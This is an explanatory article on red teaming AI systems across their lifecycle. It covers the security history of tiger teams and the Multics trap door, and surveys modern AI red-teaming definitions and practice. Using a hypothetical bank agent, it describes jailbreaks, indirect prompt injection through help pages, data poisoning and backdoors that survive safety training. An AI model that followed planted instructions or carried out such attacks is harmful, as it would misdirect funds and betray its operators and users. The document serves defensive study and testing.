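# Red teaming AI systems across their lifecycle and supply chain

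## What AI red teaming is and which parts of a system it can attack

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system with its owner's permission to find out how an unauthorized attacker could make it fail. The people who carry out the attack are called the red team. Security engineers red teamed computer networks for decades before AI developers adopted the practice, and most of its vocabulary comes from them.

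The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines these terms in its glossary. Under the *red team* entry, the team needs the organisation's authority and aims to improve the defences by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works against it. The blue team defends the system and responds to attacks. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team defends against mock attackers over a significant period, in realistic conditions, under rules that a neutral group of referees helps to set.

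A penetration test is usually narrower than a red team exercise. Testers try to break into a defined system and report how far they got. The definitions collected under NIST's *penetration testing* include working under "specific constraints", using real attackers' tools, and looking for combinations of small flaws that give more access than any one flaw would. A penetration tester who gets into a company's payroll server has largely finished, while a red team would also check whether anyone noticed the break-in.

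Either exercise needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they can reach. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. Both sides also need to agree on rules of engagement before testing starts, covering scope, permitted actions, stopping conditions and reporting. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence a system or read from it. NIST's *attack surface* entry places these points on the system's boundary.

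The term is looser when applied to AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, defines red teaming as structured testing, "often adopting adversarial methods", that looks for flaws, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. The word "often" means that tests with no simulated adversary also count, and people still dispute what the term should cover. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) places AI red teaming inside TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), the wider process of checking that a system is fit for use. According to that paper, the practice lacks a coherent theory, but its main aim seems to be coverage, meaning a view of all the ways a system could do harm.

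### The parts of an AI system

In a hypothetical example, a bank wants software that can handle customers' questions. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves). The bank then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on customer-service transcripts it has bought. The finished system runs on a rented cloud and can read the bank's help pages and issue refunds of up to €200. The system is an agent because the model can use tools to act over several steps.

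The bank can inspect the transcripts it bought, but it has probably never seen the data used to train the original model. Nobody could read all of that data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 520 billion weights efficiently may take 11 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Developers gather that much text from across the web, including from pages controlled by strangers. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what later downloaders receive.

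The next target is the training software, meaning the code libraries, saved files and machines that turn data into weights. Much of it has the same weaknesses as other software. In an introduction to its AI red team, NVIDIA points out that MLflow, a tool for tracking training runs, required no login by default, and that engineers often start Jupyter notebook servers, where they write and run code, with the login turned off. Files in one common format for saved models can also run code on the computer that opens them.

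An attacker who copies a private model's weights can run the model without its owner's controls, and one who can alter the weights can change the model's behaviour. The bank's base model is already public, so the bank loses nothing if someone copies it. But its fine-tuned version was trained on conversations with real customers, and stealing it could expose them because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model.

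The application is the code around the model that assembles the model's input and determines how its output is used. It adds a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, to the customer's message and any help page the agent opens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker can pass off one as the other. Tools increase the harm an attack can do. For example, an attack that would otherwise only produce a wrong sentence can lose the bank money if the model has access to the refund tool.

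A red team can also attack the hosting, which includes the rented machines, the storage, the network and the accounts that control them. In one of NVIDIA's practice scenarios, a company leaves its production models in publicly accessible storage, and an outsider changes the files. NVIDIA asks who is responsible for the models in such cases, and whether those people would know about a change. These questions concern the last part of the system, the people who run it. At the bank, they include the engineers with passwords, the staff who edit help pages and whoever reads the alerts.

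Most of these parts come from outside suppliers, whose data, models, software, hardware and services make up the supply chain. NVIDIA warns that machine-learning systems tend to be so tightly integrated that a break-in at one phase of development probably affects the others. Google's *SAIF Map*, a chart of where risks enter AI development, sorts the components into data, infrastructure, model and application. The guided tour in the *SAIF Risk Map* lists fifteen risks across these components, including poisoned data, theft of the model and unwanted actions by an agent. A team that only types hostile messages into a chat window will miss many of these risks.

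### Four attacks, and how testers count successes

A jailbreak is a user input that makes a model produce output that its safeguards should block. Safeguards are the training, filters, permissions and monitoring meant to prevent harmful outputs or actions. For example, a customer has jailbroken the bank's agent if they present a request for money-laundering advice as a scene from a novel and the agent supplies the advice.

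In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, so that the model serves the attacker instead of its user or operator. At the bank, the text could be on a help page that the agent opens to answer a customer's innocent question, and the planted instructions would then redirect the agent. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and also use "prompt injection" for cases where a user types overriding instructions directly. The narrower sense is more useful for a threat model, because the user is then a possible victim and the attacker needs a way to alter the page.

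Data poisoning means altering training data to change the resulting model's behaviour. Somebody at the firm that sold the transcripts could add conversations in which the clerk grants refunds against the rules, and the agent might learn to do the same. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker may need to control only a relatively small portion of a dataset.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model looks normal. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning training data, or publish a model that already has one. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and further safety training. The bank therefore can't assume that training on its own transcripts has removed any backdoor from the model it downloaded.

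These attacks require different kinds of access, so a red team has to start with the threat model. Jailbreaking requires only the ability to send the model messages, which Vassilev and colleagues call query access. Prompt injection through a help page requires control of a resource the model reads, and data poisoning requires control of some training data. An attacker who can change the weights has model control, and can add a backdoor or train the model to stop refusing. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the weights, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how it works inside.

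Red teams that make many attempts often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful under stated conditions. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another language model. Suppose a team sends the bank's agent 200 hostile messages, the agent promises an improper refund in 30 cases, and the payment system pays out in 6. The rate is 15% if a promise counts as success and 3% if only a payment does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such differences in what counts as success undermine many published comparisons. In its hypothetical case, one jailbreaking method scores 65% and another 40% on the same system. The first method succeeded more often in that test, according to the judge, but the claim that it is better in general needs further evidence.

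### Seven stages at which to test

An attacker can reach some of these parts long before the first customer types a message. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, divide the life of an AI system into seven stages and describe what a red team should examine at each. Applied to the bank, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What can be attacked | What a test would try at the bank |
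|---|---|---|
| Inception | The case for building the system, and assumptions about who might abuse it | Ask whether refunds need a language model at all; make managers write down what the agent must never do |
| Design | The architecture, data flows, choice of outside components and plans for oversight | Trace on paper how text from a help page could reach the refund tool; ask who could halt a run of bad refunds |
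| Data | Sources, storage, access rights and claims of anonymity | Add harmless marked records to a test copy of the transcripts and see whether checks find them; attempt to identify customers in "anonymous" conversations |
| Development | Code libraries, saved models, training machines and links to existing systems | Offer the build process an altered model file in a test environment and see whether it accepts the file |
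| Deployment | The route by which updates reach the live service, the service itself and the outside services it needs | Send hostile input through the chat and through help pages; make an update fail and watch what still works |
| Maintenance | Monitoring, alerts, incident response and decisions about retraining | Stage a series of suspicious refunds and time the staff's response; check whether anyone tracks a slow decline in the answers |
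| Retirement | Leftover data, backups and systems that still depend on the old one | Search old backups for transcripts; check whether the retired agent can still reach the payment system |

The first two rows consist mostly of questions. Majumdar and colleagues include these questions because they see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, open to lawyers and managers as well as engineers. Under NIST's security definition, a meeting about whether the bank needs AI would hardly count, since nobody emulates an attack. The meeting is still useful in practice. If the designers let the agent only propose refunds to a clerk, rather than pay them itself, they limit the damage from every later jailbreak or injection, including those that testers miss.

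The lifecycle doesn't have to be divided into seven phases. NVIDIA's version has eight, with no separate design phase but separate phases for data collection, data processing, training and evaluation. Vassilev and colleagues mainly distinguish attacks on training from attacks on the deployed model. This is enough to classify attacks, but it covers little of what happens after the system is shut down.

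Majumdar and colleagues also distinguish two levels of testing. Macro-level red teaming covers the whole system across all seven stages. Micro-level red teaming examines the model alone, to find the limits of its capabilities, the unusual inputs that expose unexpected behaviour, and the risks it would carry into any product. At the bank, a model test might measure how often the model obeys an instruction planted in a document. A system test would check who can edit the help pages, whether the refund then goes through, and whether the fraud team sees it. The two tests can lead to different conclusions. A model that often obeys planted instructions may do little damage if the payment system is strict, while one that rarely obeys them can still lose the bank a lot of money over a million conversations.

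The paper criticises most AI red teaming for staying at the micro level. It proposes using knowledge of the system to decide which model tests to run, and re-examining the system when a flaw is found in the model. This seems sensible, but the paper reports no trial showing that teams that follow the scheme find more than teams that don't. It also concedes that cybersecurity methods may not carry over fully to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic.

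### Security and safety

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates AI security (defending systems against malicious actors) from AI safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction). The bank has a security problem if an outsider plants text on a help page and collects refunds, and a safety problem if the agent, with no attacker involved, gives a customer in debt confidently wrong advice about a missed payment.

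Jailbreaks fall under both headings. Vassilev and colleagues list four goals an attacker of generative AI may have. Three are familiar from older computer security: disabling the system, making it work against its purpose, and getting private information. The fourth, which they call misuse enablement, is getting around the owner's restrictions so that the system will help with something harmful. A jailbreak is an attack, as in security, but it may hurt a third party who has never dealt with the bank.

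Teams that look only at safety or only at security leave gaps. In 2023, thousands of people signed up for a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON to test eight language models, chiefly by writing prompts. Drawing on that contest, CSET argues that a definition of red teaming based on prompts leans towards safety and leaves out stolen models, poisoned data and AI systems that don't take written input. Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their catalogue of attacks because it needs no adversary, so a team that worked only from such a list could pass an agent that routinely misinforms honest customers.

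NVIDIA puts security professionals and data scientists on one team or on adjacent teams. Its assessments cover conventional software flaws, weaknesses particular to models, and a category it calls harm and abuse, which includes bias and models that don't reflect the conditions in which people use them. A bank that deals in euros could have this last problem simply because of language. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing of language models still takes place in English, and many of the bank's customers will write in other languages.

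## How security engineering developed the red team

The name "red team" comes from war games, in which a red side plays the enemy and a blue side plays the home forces. The practice of red teaming computers began separately, with a problem the US military had with shared machines in the late 1960s. The engineers who worked on that problem called their attackers "tiger teams".

### Shared computers and the malicious user

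Early computers served one user at a time, so an operator could run a secret job, clear the machine and then start an unclassified one. Time-sharing computers held several people's programs in memory at once, and only the operating system kept them apart. A programmer with no security clearance could be sharing a computer with an officer who had top-secret files on it.

In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), Willis Ware of the research organisation RAND pointed to weaknesses in staff, hardware, software and communications, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might concentrate on a computer network. Later that year he took charge of a Pentagon task force on computer security, which produced the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970). The task force admitted that everything in the report could be found in a well-stocked technical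 library, but classified it CONFIDENTIAL because readers would tend to take it for official policy.

The Air Force then asked a panel of specialists for a research plan, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out their conclusions. James Anderson, a consultant, thought that the criteria Ware's task force had given for a secure system were necessary but not sufficient. His panel concentrated on what it called the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes programs to get around the controls. The Air Force was dealing with this threat by buying separate computers, running classified jobs at night, or clearing every user to the highest level of secrecy on the machine. The panel estimated that these practices cost about $100 million a year.

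Tiger teams had already attacked several systems, and according to Anderson every known attempt had succeeded. The panel estimated what a break-in would cost the attacker in four cases:

| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | None | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of the operating system rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
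| Redesigned and rewritten throughout | $10 million | "Blocked" |

The panel that produced these figures wanted the Air Force to fund the kind of system in the last row. Nobody had yet built one, so "blocked" was a prediction. The panel had better evidence for the second row. After one successful break-in, the user and the manufacturer of a large system spent 10 to 15 person-years making and testing more than 250 changes. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work.

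### What a failed attack proves

A tiger team that breaks into a system proves that a flaw exists. Anderson (1972) argued in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that if the team fails, the system's security is unknown, because the result depends so much on the team's skill and experience. He concluded that a failed attack gave officials no grounds for approving a system for secret work. Some route might remain undiscovered, and the manufacturer's next update could easily open a new one.

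Security engineers came to call the cycle of breaking in and repairing "penetrate and patch". Anderson's panel thought patching was a futile way to keep users with different clearances apart on one machine. It objected partly because each repair left the surrounding design unchanged, and partly because nobody could tell when to stop without a statement of what the system had to guarantee.

The panel's alternative was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, impossible for any program to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The last requirement directly addresses the tiger-team problem. People can't test everything in a large operating system, so designers should put the security decisions into a part small enough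 to test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read a file, for example, the operating system did it with that check suspended, so not every access was checked. The operating system could hardly count as the reference monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big for anyone to analyse fully. Tiger teams had also broken into it repeatedly. Their success supported the diagnosis Anderson could make from the design, which explained why the break-ins would continue.

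### The attack on Multics

Anderson's panel considered Multics one of the best starting points for a secure system. MIT had begun designing it in 1965 as a computer utility for many customers with conflicting interests, and security was a goal from the start. Honeywell sold it, and the Air Force wanted it for a data centre in the Pentagon. *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 retrospective by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, reports that the Air Force proposed a joint project to improve the system's security, but Honeywell declined because it thought Multics was already secure enough. Karger and Schell, then Air Force officers, attacked Multics to show that it wasn't, and published their report in June 1974.

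The two had less than half of one person's working time for the job, so they aimed to find only one vulnerability in each of three areas: hardware, software and procedures. They would suppose a weakness, verify that it existed, and practise exploiting it on an Air Force installation of Multics in Rome, New York. They used the finished program against the installation at MIT only after this practice. As a result, MIT's staff had at most one odd event to notice, rather than the series of failures that experimenting on their system would have caused.

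To test the hardware, Karger and Schell wrote a program that ran during ordinary sessions and regularly attempted operations that the processor should refuse. Over 1,100 operating hours, it found no component failure that weakened security. It did find an undocumented instruction, which seemed harmless, and a security flaw in the processor's design. Under certain conditions, the processor carried out an instruction without checking whether the program had permission to use the data. The test was meant to detect parts that failed at random, but this flaw was always present, even when the machine was working as built.

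The software had several flaws. A user's program could get past the code that checked its requests by supplying an address that pointed to a permitted place when the system checked it and to a forbidden place when the system used it. Another flaw arose when the developers, to make the system faster, moved a privileged routine out of the protected core to where users' programs could reach it.

Once they had control, Karger and Schell could attack the procedures that administrators relied on. They obtained and deciphered the password file, and they could change the identity under which their program ran. They also reset files' modification dates, which made up most of the audit trail that Multics then kept.

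Despite all this, they judged Multics's design principles significantly better than those of other systems of the day, and thought the Pentagon could use it in a benign environment where every user had at least a Secret clearance. But it was not certifiably secure, and the Air Force could not safely open it to users without clearances. To allow that, its developers would have to rebuild it around a security kernel, the software that implements a reference monitor.

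The retrospective gives some support to the emphasis on design. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than it has reserved space for and overwrites neighbouring memory. Buffer overflows were among the most common ways to break into a computer in 2002, yet Karger and Schell found essentially none in the published history of Multics flaws. Multics programmers mostly used PL/I, a language that required a maximum length for every string of text, and the hardware blocked data from being run as code. Testers of other systems were still finding overflows one at a time decades after Multics had made them rare.

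### The trap door that reached the Pentagon

A trap door is a hidden way past a system's controls. Anderson's panel knew of no case in which someone had planted one maliciously, but it saw no technical obstacle to doing so. Computer centres installed their suppliers' updates without question, so an attacker could deliver a trap door in an update.

Karger and Schell installed a trap door in the Multics development system at MIT, which Honeywell used to prepare the software for its customers, and later verified that Honeywell had delivered it to the Pentagon. They had made the trap door harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it usable. Their report included a hint about its location, but nobody found it until roughly a year after publication, when people conducting an intensive security audit at General Motors, another Multics customer, noticed that a routine was returning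 a strange error.

The report also described how a trap door could survive even if the customer inspected the source code, the human-readable version of the program, and compiled a fresh copy from it. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code. But an attacker could alter the compiler, which translates source code into a program the computer can run. The altered compiler would add a trap door to the operating system whenever it translated the relevant part. It would also recognise its own source code and add the alteration to every new copy of itself, so the customer would find nothing wrong in the source code of either the operating system or the compiler.

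Karger and Schell described this attack without building it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built a version for an early Unix system and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document". Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint. Attackers now take the same kind of route, through the software packages and AI models that developers download.

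A trap door of this kind shows the tiger team's limit most clearly. Karger and Schell had protected an earlier one, on an older Multics processor, with a password so that no user or tester would set it off by accident. If a trap door opens only for one string of eight lower-case letters, a tester trying a million strings a day would need about 570 years to try all of the roughly 209 billion possibilities. The trigger of a backdoor in an AI model works in the same way. In 2002 Karger and Schell called quality tests and authorised hacking "utterly useless" for detecting such a trap door, but they also wrote that penetration tests find some vulnerabilities, which owners can repair. One of them was working in IBM's ethical hacking laboratory at the time.

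### Flaw hypotheses and security grades

Clark Weissman, a member of Anderson's panel, worked on making the attacks more systematic. He and his colleagues at the System Development Corporation, a US software company, developed the flaw hypothesis method in the early 1970s.

The team starts by studying the system's manuals, source code and internal controls to learn what the system is supposed to protect and how. It then lists suspected flaws, drawing on mistakes that people have found in similar systems and on places where the documentation is vague or where one part of the system trusts another. The team ranks these hypotheses by how likely they are, how much an attacker would gain and how much work a test would take. It tries to confirm the highest-ranked ones by reading the code, and runs a live test if that is inconclusive. When the team confirms a flaw, it looks for others of the same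 type, which may add new entries to the list. In a later account, Weissman added a final stage in which the team recommends repairs.

To find the faulty address check in Multics, for example, a team would note that privileged code looks at a user's address twice, once to check it and once to use it. The team would suppose that the address can change in between, look for a kind of address that does so, and write a small program to try it. If the program worked, the team would search the system for every other place where a check and a use are separate, because repairing the one faulty routine would leave those unchanged.

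The method gives the owner a record of what the team considered, including suspected flaws it had no time to test. The record still covers only what the team thought of, so finding no flaws is weak evidence that the system is secure.

The US Department of Defense dealt with this weakness by making attacks one part of a larger evaluation. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for its cover, came out in 1983 and became a departmental standard in December 1985. It graded systems from D, for those that met no higher grade, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. At C2, evaluators tested the security features and searched for obvious flaws. A B2 system needed a formal model of its security policy and a structured design, and evaluators had to find it "relatively resistant to penetration". At B3, they had to find it resistant without that qualification, and the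 system had to meet the requirements of a reference monitor. A1 added a formal specification and proofs that it agreed with the security model.

The Orange Book's guidelines also called for more tests at higher grades. Evaluators were to devise at least five of their own for a system in division C, fifteen in division B and twenty-five in division A. Twenty-five tests of an operating system would prove little by themselves. They made more sense when the system's designers had already explained why an attack should fail, because the testers could aim at the steps in that explanation. The compiler attack also influenced the rules for A1, which required developers to generate new versions from source code with a compiler that they kept under strict control.

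Multics received a B2 grade in 1985, eleven years after the attack. The kernel that Karger and Schell had considered essential never reached evaluation, because the Air Force ordered an end to its computer security research in August 1976.

### Testing the defenders as well

An Orange Book evaluation assessed a product and gave little information about whether the people running it would notice an intruder, although Karger and Schell had shown how easily an intruder could erase the evidence. They returned to this problem in 2002, when companies were buying intrusion detection systems, programs that raise an alarm on signs of an attack. Evaluators mostly tested these programs by replaying recorded attacks. Karger and Schell wanted the tests to use a well-funded professional attacker who would rehearse on a duplicate machine and delete the records immediately after getting in.

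By then the US military had run a large exercise of this kind, Eligible Receiver 97. In June 1997 a National Security Agency team played hackers working for a hostile state, and most of the defenders had no warning. The team could use only publicly available tools, and it only simulated attacks on civilian services such as electricity supply, but it got into computers at the US Pacific Command and the Pentagon within days. Few of the people whose networks it entered noticed, and the exercise exposed confusion about who should coordinate a response. The exercise and real intrusions in early 1998 led the Pentagon to set up a joint task force at the end of that year to defend its networks.

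Financial regulators later made this kind of exercise routine. The Bank of England launched a scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, specialists first study which criminals or states are likely to attack a particular bank, and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the systems the bank uses to serve customers. The bank's ordinary defenders don't know about the test, but a small group inside the bank does and can stop it. If the red team gets stuck, this group may give it some access so that it can also test the systems behind the barrier.

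Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how supervisors choose the firms, when a firm may use its own staff as testers, and what must happen in each phase, including the repairs. The active attack must last at least twelve weeks, which gives testers time to move as slowly as a patient intruder would and defenders a fair chance to catch them.

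The European Central Bank updated TIBER-EU in February 2025 to match. One change made purple teaming mandatory, according to *Threat-Led Penetration Testing for DORA*, a guide from Blaze Infosec, a testing company. In purple teaming, the red and blue teams work together, typically reviewing the attack so that the defenders can see what they missed. Banks and supervisors keep individual test results confidential, so outsiders have little evidence on whether tested banks suffer fewer break-ins.

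### Conditions for a useful attack

The exercises that led to changes had a realistic adversary. Rumors spread that Karger and Schell had succeeded only because they had privileged access to Multics. Karger and Schell reply that they used no privileged accounts on the systems they broke into. They did have such accounts at Rome and the Pentagon, which they used to rehearse and to check that the trap door had arrived. They also had the source code, but so did any user at MIT. A foreign agent with an ordinary account could have done much the same, which made the result hard for Honeywell to dismiss.

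They were not fully independent. Both had worked on Multics at MIT, although they had left months before anyone considered the evaluation, and the Air Force wanted evidence that Multics needed improvement. This bias matters little for the flaws they demonstrated, since Honeywell could check whether an attack worked. Bias is more worrying when a supplier's own testers find nothing, because a customer can't easily tell whether the system is strong or the attack was half-hearted. DORA puts conditions on the use of internal testers, and a bank that uses them must still bring in outsiders for every third test.

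Karger and Schell also worked under rules that required them to avoid doing real harm. The Air Force's contracts for computer time at MIT and from Honeywell in Phoenix stated that it was for security testing. The two kept their attack programs encrypted except when in use, and locked the deciphered passwords in a safe approved for top-secret papers. Even so, for several years MIT's staff contacted them whenever the system crashed without explanation, in case a forgotten trap door was responsible. They say they left none behind, but that is hard to reconcile with their own account of the harmless one that was found a year after publication, which suggests how difficult a thorough clean-up can be. AI developers face similar questions when they agree on rules of engagement.

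Honeywell issued a press release saying that the Air Force had found some problems in Multics, that they were all fixed, and that Multics was now "certified". The problems were real, but they had not all been fixed, and Multics had not been certified. Karger and Schell responded by making a quotation from the press release appear on the Multics operator's console, where no outsider should have been able to print anything. They delayed publication until Honeywell had fixed the flaws behind every break-in they described. Honeywell also added stronger access controls and shipped them to all Multics customers as standard, so Multics developers had to make their programs work with the controls switched on. Other manufacturers later sold such controls as an optional extra, and many application developers for those systems didn't know the option existed.

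## How AI developers and regulators adopted red teaming

Researchers attacked machine-learning models for years before AI companies had red teams. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a classifier less accurate by adding a few chosen examples to its training data. A year later Christian Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers mislabel pictures by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and one that fools one classifier often fools others trained by different people. Many papers on attacks and defences followed, but more than a decade later *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reported little progress in making image classifiers resist adversarial examples.

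A typical paper in this research took a model, assumed that an attacker could alter its input, and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. The researchers were usually not working for a client or product owner, and they had no rules of engagement to agree on.

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* also dates the idea to several years before the current wave of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media).

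### From attacking systems to prompting models

The meaning of "red teaming" shifted when developers of language models adopted the term. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write questions to provoke offensive answers from another. Later that year Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published almost 39,000 attempts by paid crowdworkers to get harmful answers from chatbots. Both groups called this red teaming, though their attackers could only send messages and nobody tried to steal the model or tamper with its training data. An attack succeeded if the reply was offensive or harmful enough.

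Majumdar and colleagues recall that few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That July, seven companies promised the White House that they would carry out internal and external red teaming of their models. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, a paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that every major developer now claims to do some form of red teaming, but finds no clear consensus on how to do it, what skills it takes or what it should lead to.

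The DEF CON contest of August 2023 probably gave the newer meaning its widest audience. More than 2,200 people took part, each with 50 minutes at a laptop to work through challenges such as getting a model to reveal a credit card number it had instructions to keep secret. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts compare this kind of prompting to boundary or stress testing, in which engineers feed a program extreme inputs to see where it breaks. Some of the organisers acknowledged that their use of "red teaming" was ambiguous.

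Prompting may have become the main form of red teaming because it is practical. A developer can let strangers test a model through a chat window without exposing the model's weights or the company's network. Anyone who can read and write can attempt an attack and see roughly whether it worked. Testing the computers used for training would require specialists whom the developer trusts a good deal.

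Researchers who studied the contest valued it for different reasons. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), which draws on fieldwork at DEF CON, concludes that red teaming works well for evaluating specific vulnerabilities but has substantial limits for judging a system's overall safety. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue for more public involvement because members of the public may recognise harms that a developer's engineers overlook.

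CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes a second DEF CON contest, held in 2024 with stricter rules. The organisers counted a behaviour as a flaw only if it significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how it should behave. Participants also had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce bad output, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The contest still consisted of prompting, but a developer could now check each report against its own claims about the model.

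### Three definitions

In October 2023, US President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with its developers. Under this definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the work, and the flaws they look for include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-team results. It also directed NIST to write guidelines, and Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop to help with them, which led to *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but much of its wording survives in NIST's own definition.

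OpenAI uses the term "red teaming" at least as broadly. When it invited outside experts to join a red teaming network in September 2023, it said the term covered a range of ways to assess risk, including exploring what a model can do, stress testing its safeguards, and using language models to generate attacks. In November 2024 it described red teaming as people or AI exploring a new system's potential risks in a structured way.

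*AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 post by Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". It treats red teaming as a subset of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The definition requires an outside evaluator but doesn't mention an attacker.

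The same piece of work can count as red teaming under one of the three definitions but not another. If the bank's own security staff plant an instruction on a help page and get the agent to pay a false refund, that would be red teaming under the executive order's and OpenAI's definitions, and a security engineer would call it that too. CISA's wording excludes it because the testers work for the bank. If the bank instead hires a firm to score the agent on a thousand ordinary customer questions, CISA's wording covers the work, although the firm has attacked nothing. A buyer who reads only that a product "has undergone red teaming" can't tell which kind of testing took place.

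### What 168 papers describe

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming to compare how the two fields describe their work. It published the results in *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025). Sinha and colleagues, several of whom also wrote that report, sort this material by the stages of a red-teaming engagement.

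The cyber papers covered the stages better overall, but none of them described a red team exploiting an AI component. All 99 AI papers did. Yet none of the AI papers reported any of these four stages:

- pre-engagement, when the team and the owner agree on goals, scope and rules
- scanning, when the team finds out which machines and services it can reach
- vulnerability analysis, when it works out which weaknesses deserve an attack
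- cyber exploitation, when it breaks in through ordinary software

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) draws two criticisms of AI red teaming from the SEI report. The first, which Majumdar and colleagues also make, is of teams that test only the model. The second is that AI red teams don't connect their findings to real-world harm. Researchers tend to work on making an attack more efficient without asking how much damage it could do.

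The counts cover only published work. A researcher who writes about a new jailbreaking method needs no client, so the paper has no pre-engagement stage to report. Commercial testers' clients usually want the results kept secret. How the papers were sorted may also explain part of the contrast. A reviewer could reasonably file a security team's paper on attacking a language model under AI, which would leave the cyber group with no AI attacks almost by definition.

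Microsoft's AI red team carried out 80 operations on 100 products from 2021 onwards, according to SC Media. Of these products, 45% were AI-powered apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, which are Microsoft's AI assistants. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that in one case the team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, inside an AI application. The outdated copy allowed server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider makes a server send requests on their behalf. The team's work in this case was cyber exploitation, the stage that none of the 99 papers reported.

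One large company with a long-established team is weak evidence about other organizations. The SEI comparison still shows what newcomers would leave out if they learned from the AI red teaming literature.

### Whether AI needs its own red teams

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Their main argument is that attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through a model or a web server, so a team that tests only one of these isn't imitating a real adversary. Testing the two separately isn't enough either, because parts that are safe alone can be unsafe when combined. Engineers can also build a secure system around an insecure model if they add the right controls.

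Their other argument is that extending the existing cybersecurity institutions should be cheaper than building new ones for AI. Security engineers already have rules of engagement, threat modelling methods, procedures for reporting flaws, and shared toolkits such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which collect many attack programs in one place, whereas AI red teams mostly have research code that nobody maintains. Cyber red teams have also adapted before, to the internet, cloud computing and connected devices.

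Sinha and colleagues accept that AI brings new difficulties. Engineers often can't tell why a model failed, many failures appear only in rare situations, and some flaws have no known fix. But the researchers say security engineers have faced this last problem too. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the internet still relies on an insecure protocol for routing traffic because it is too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones harder and adds layers of defence.

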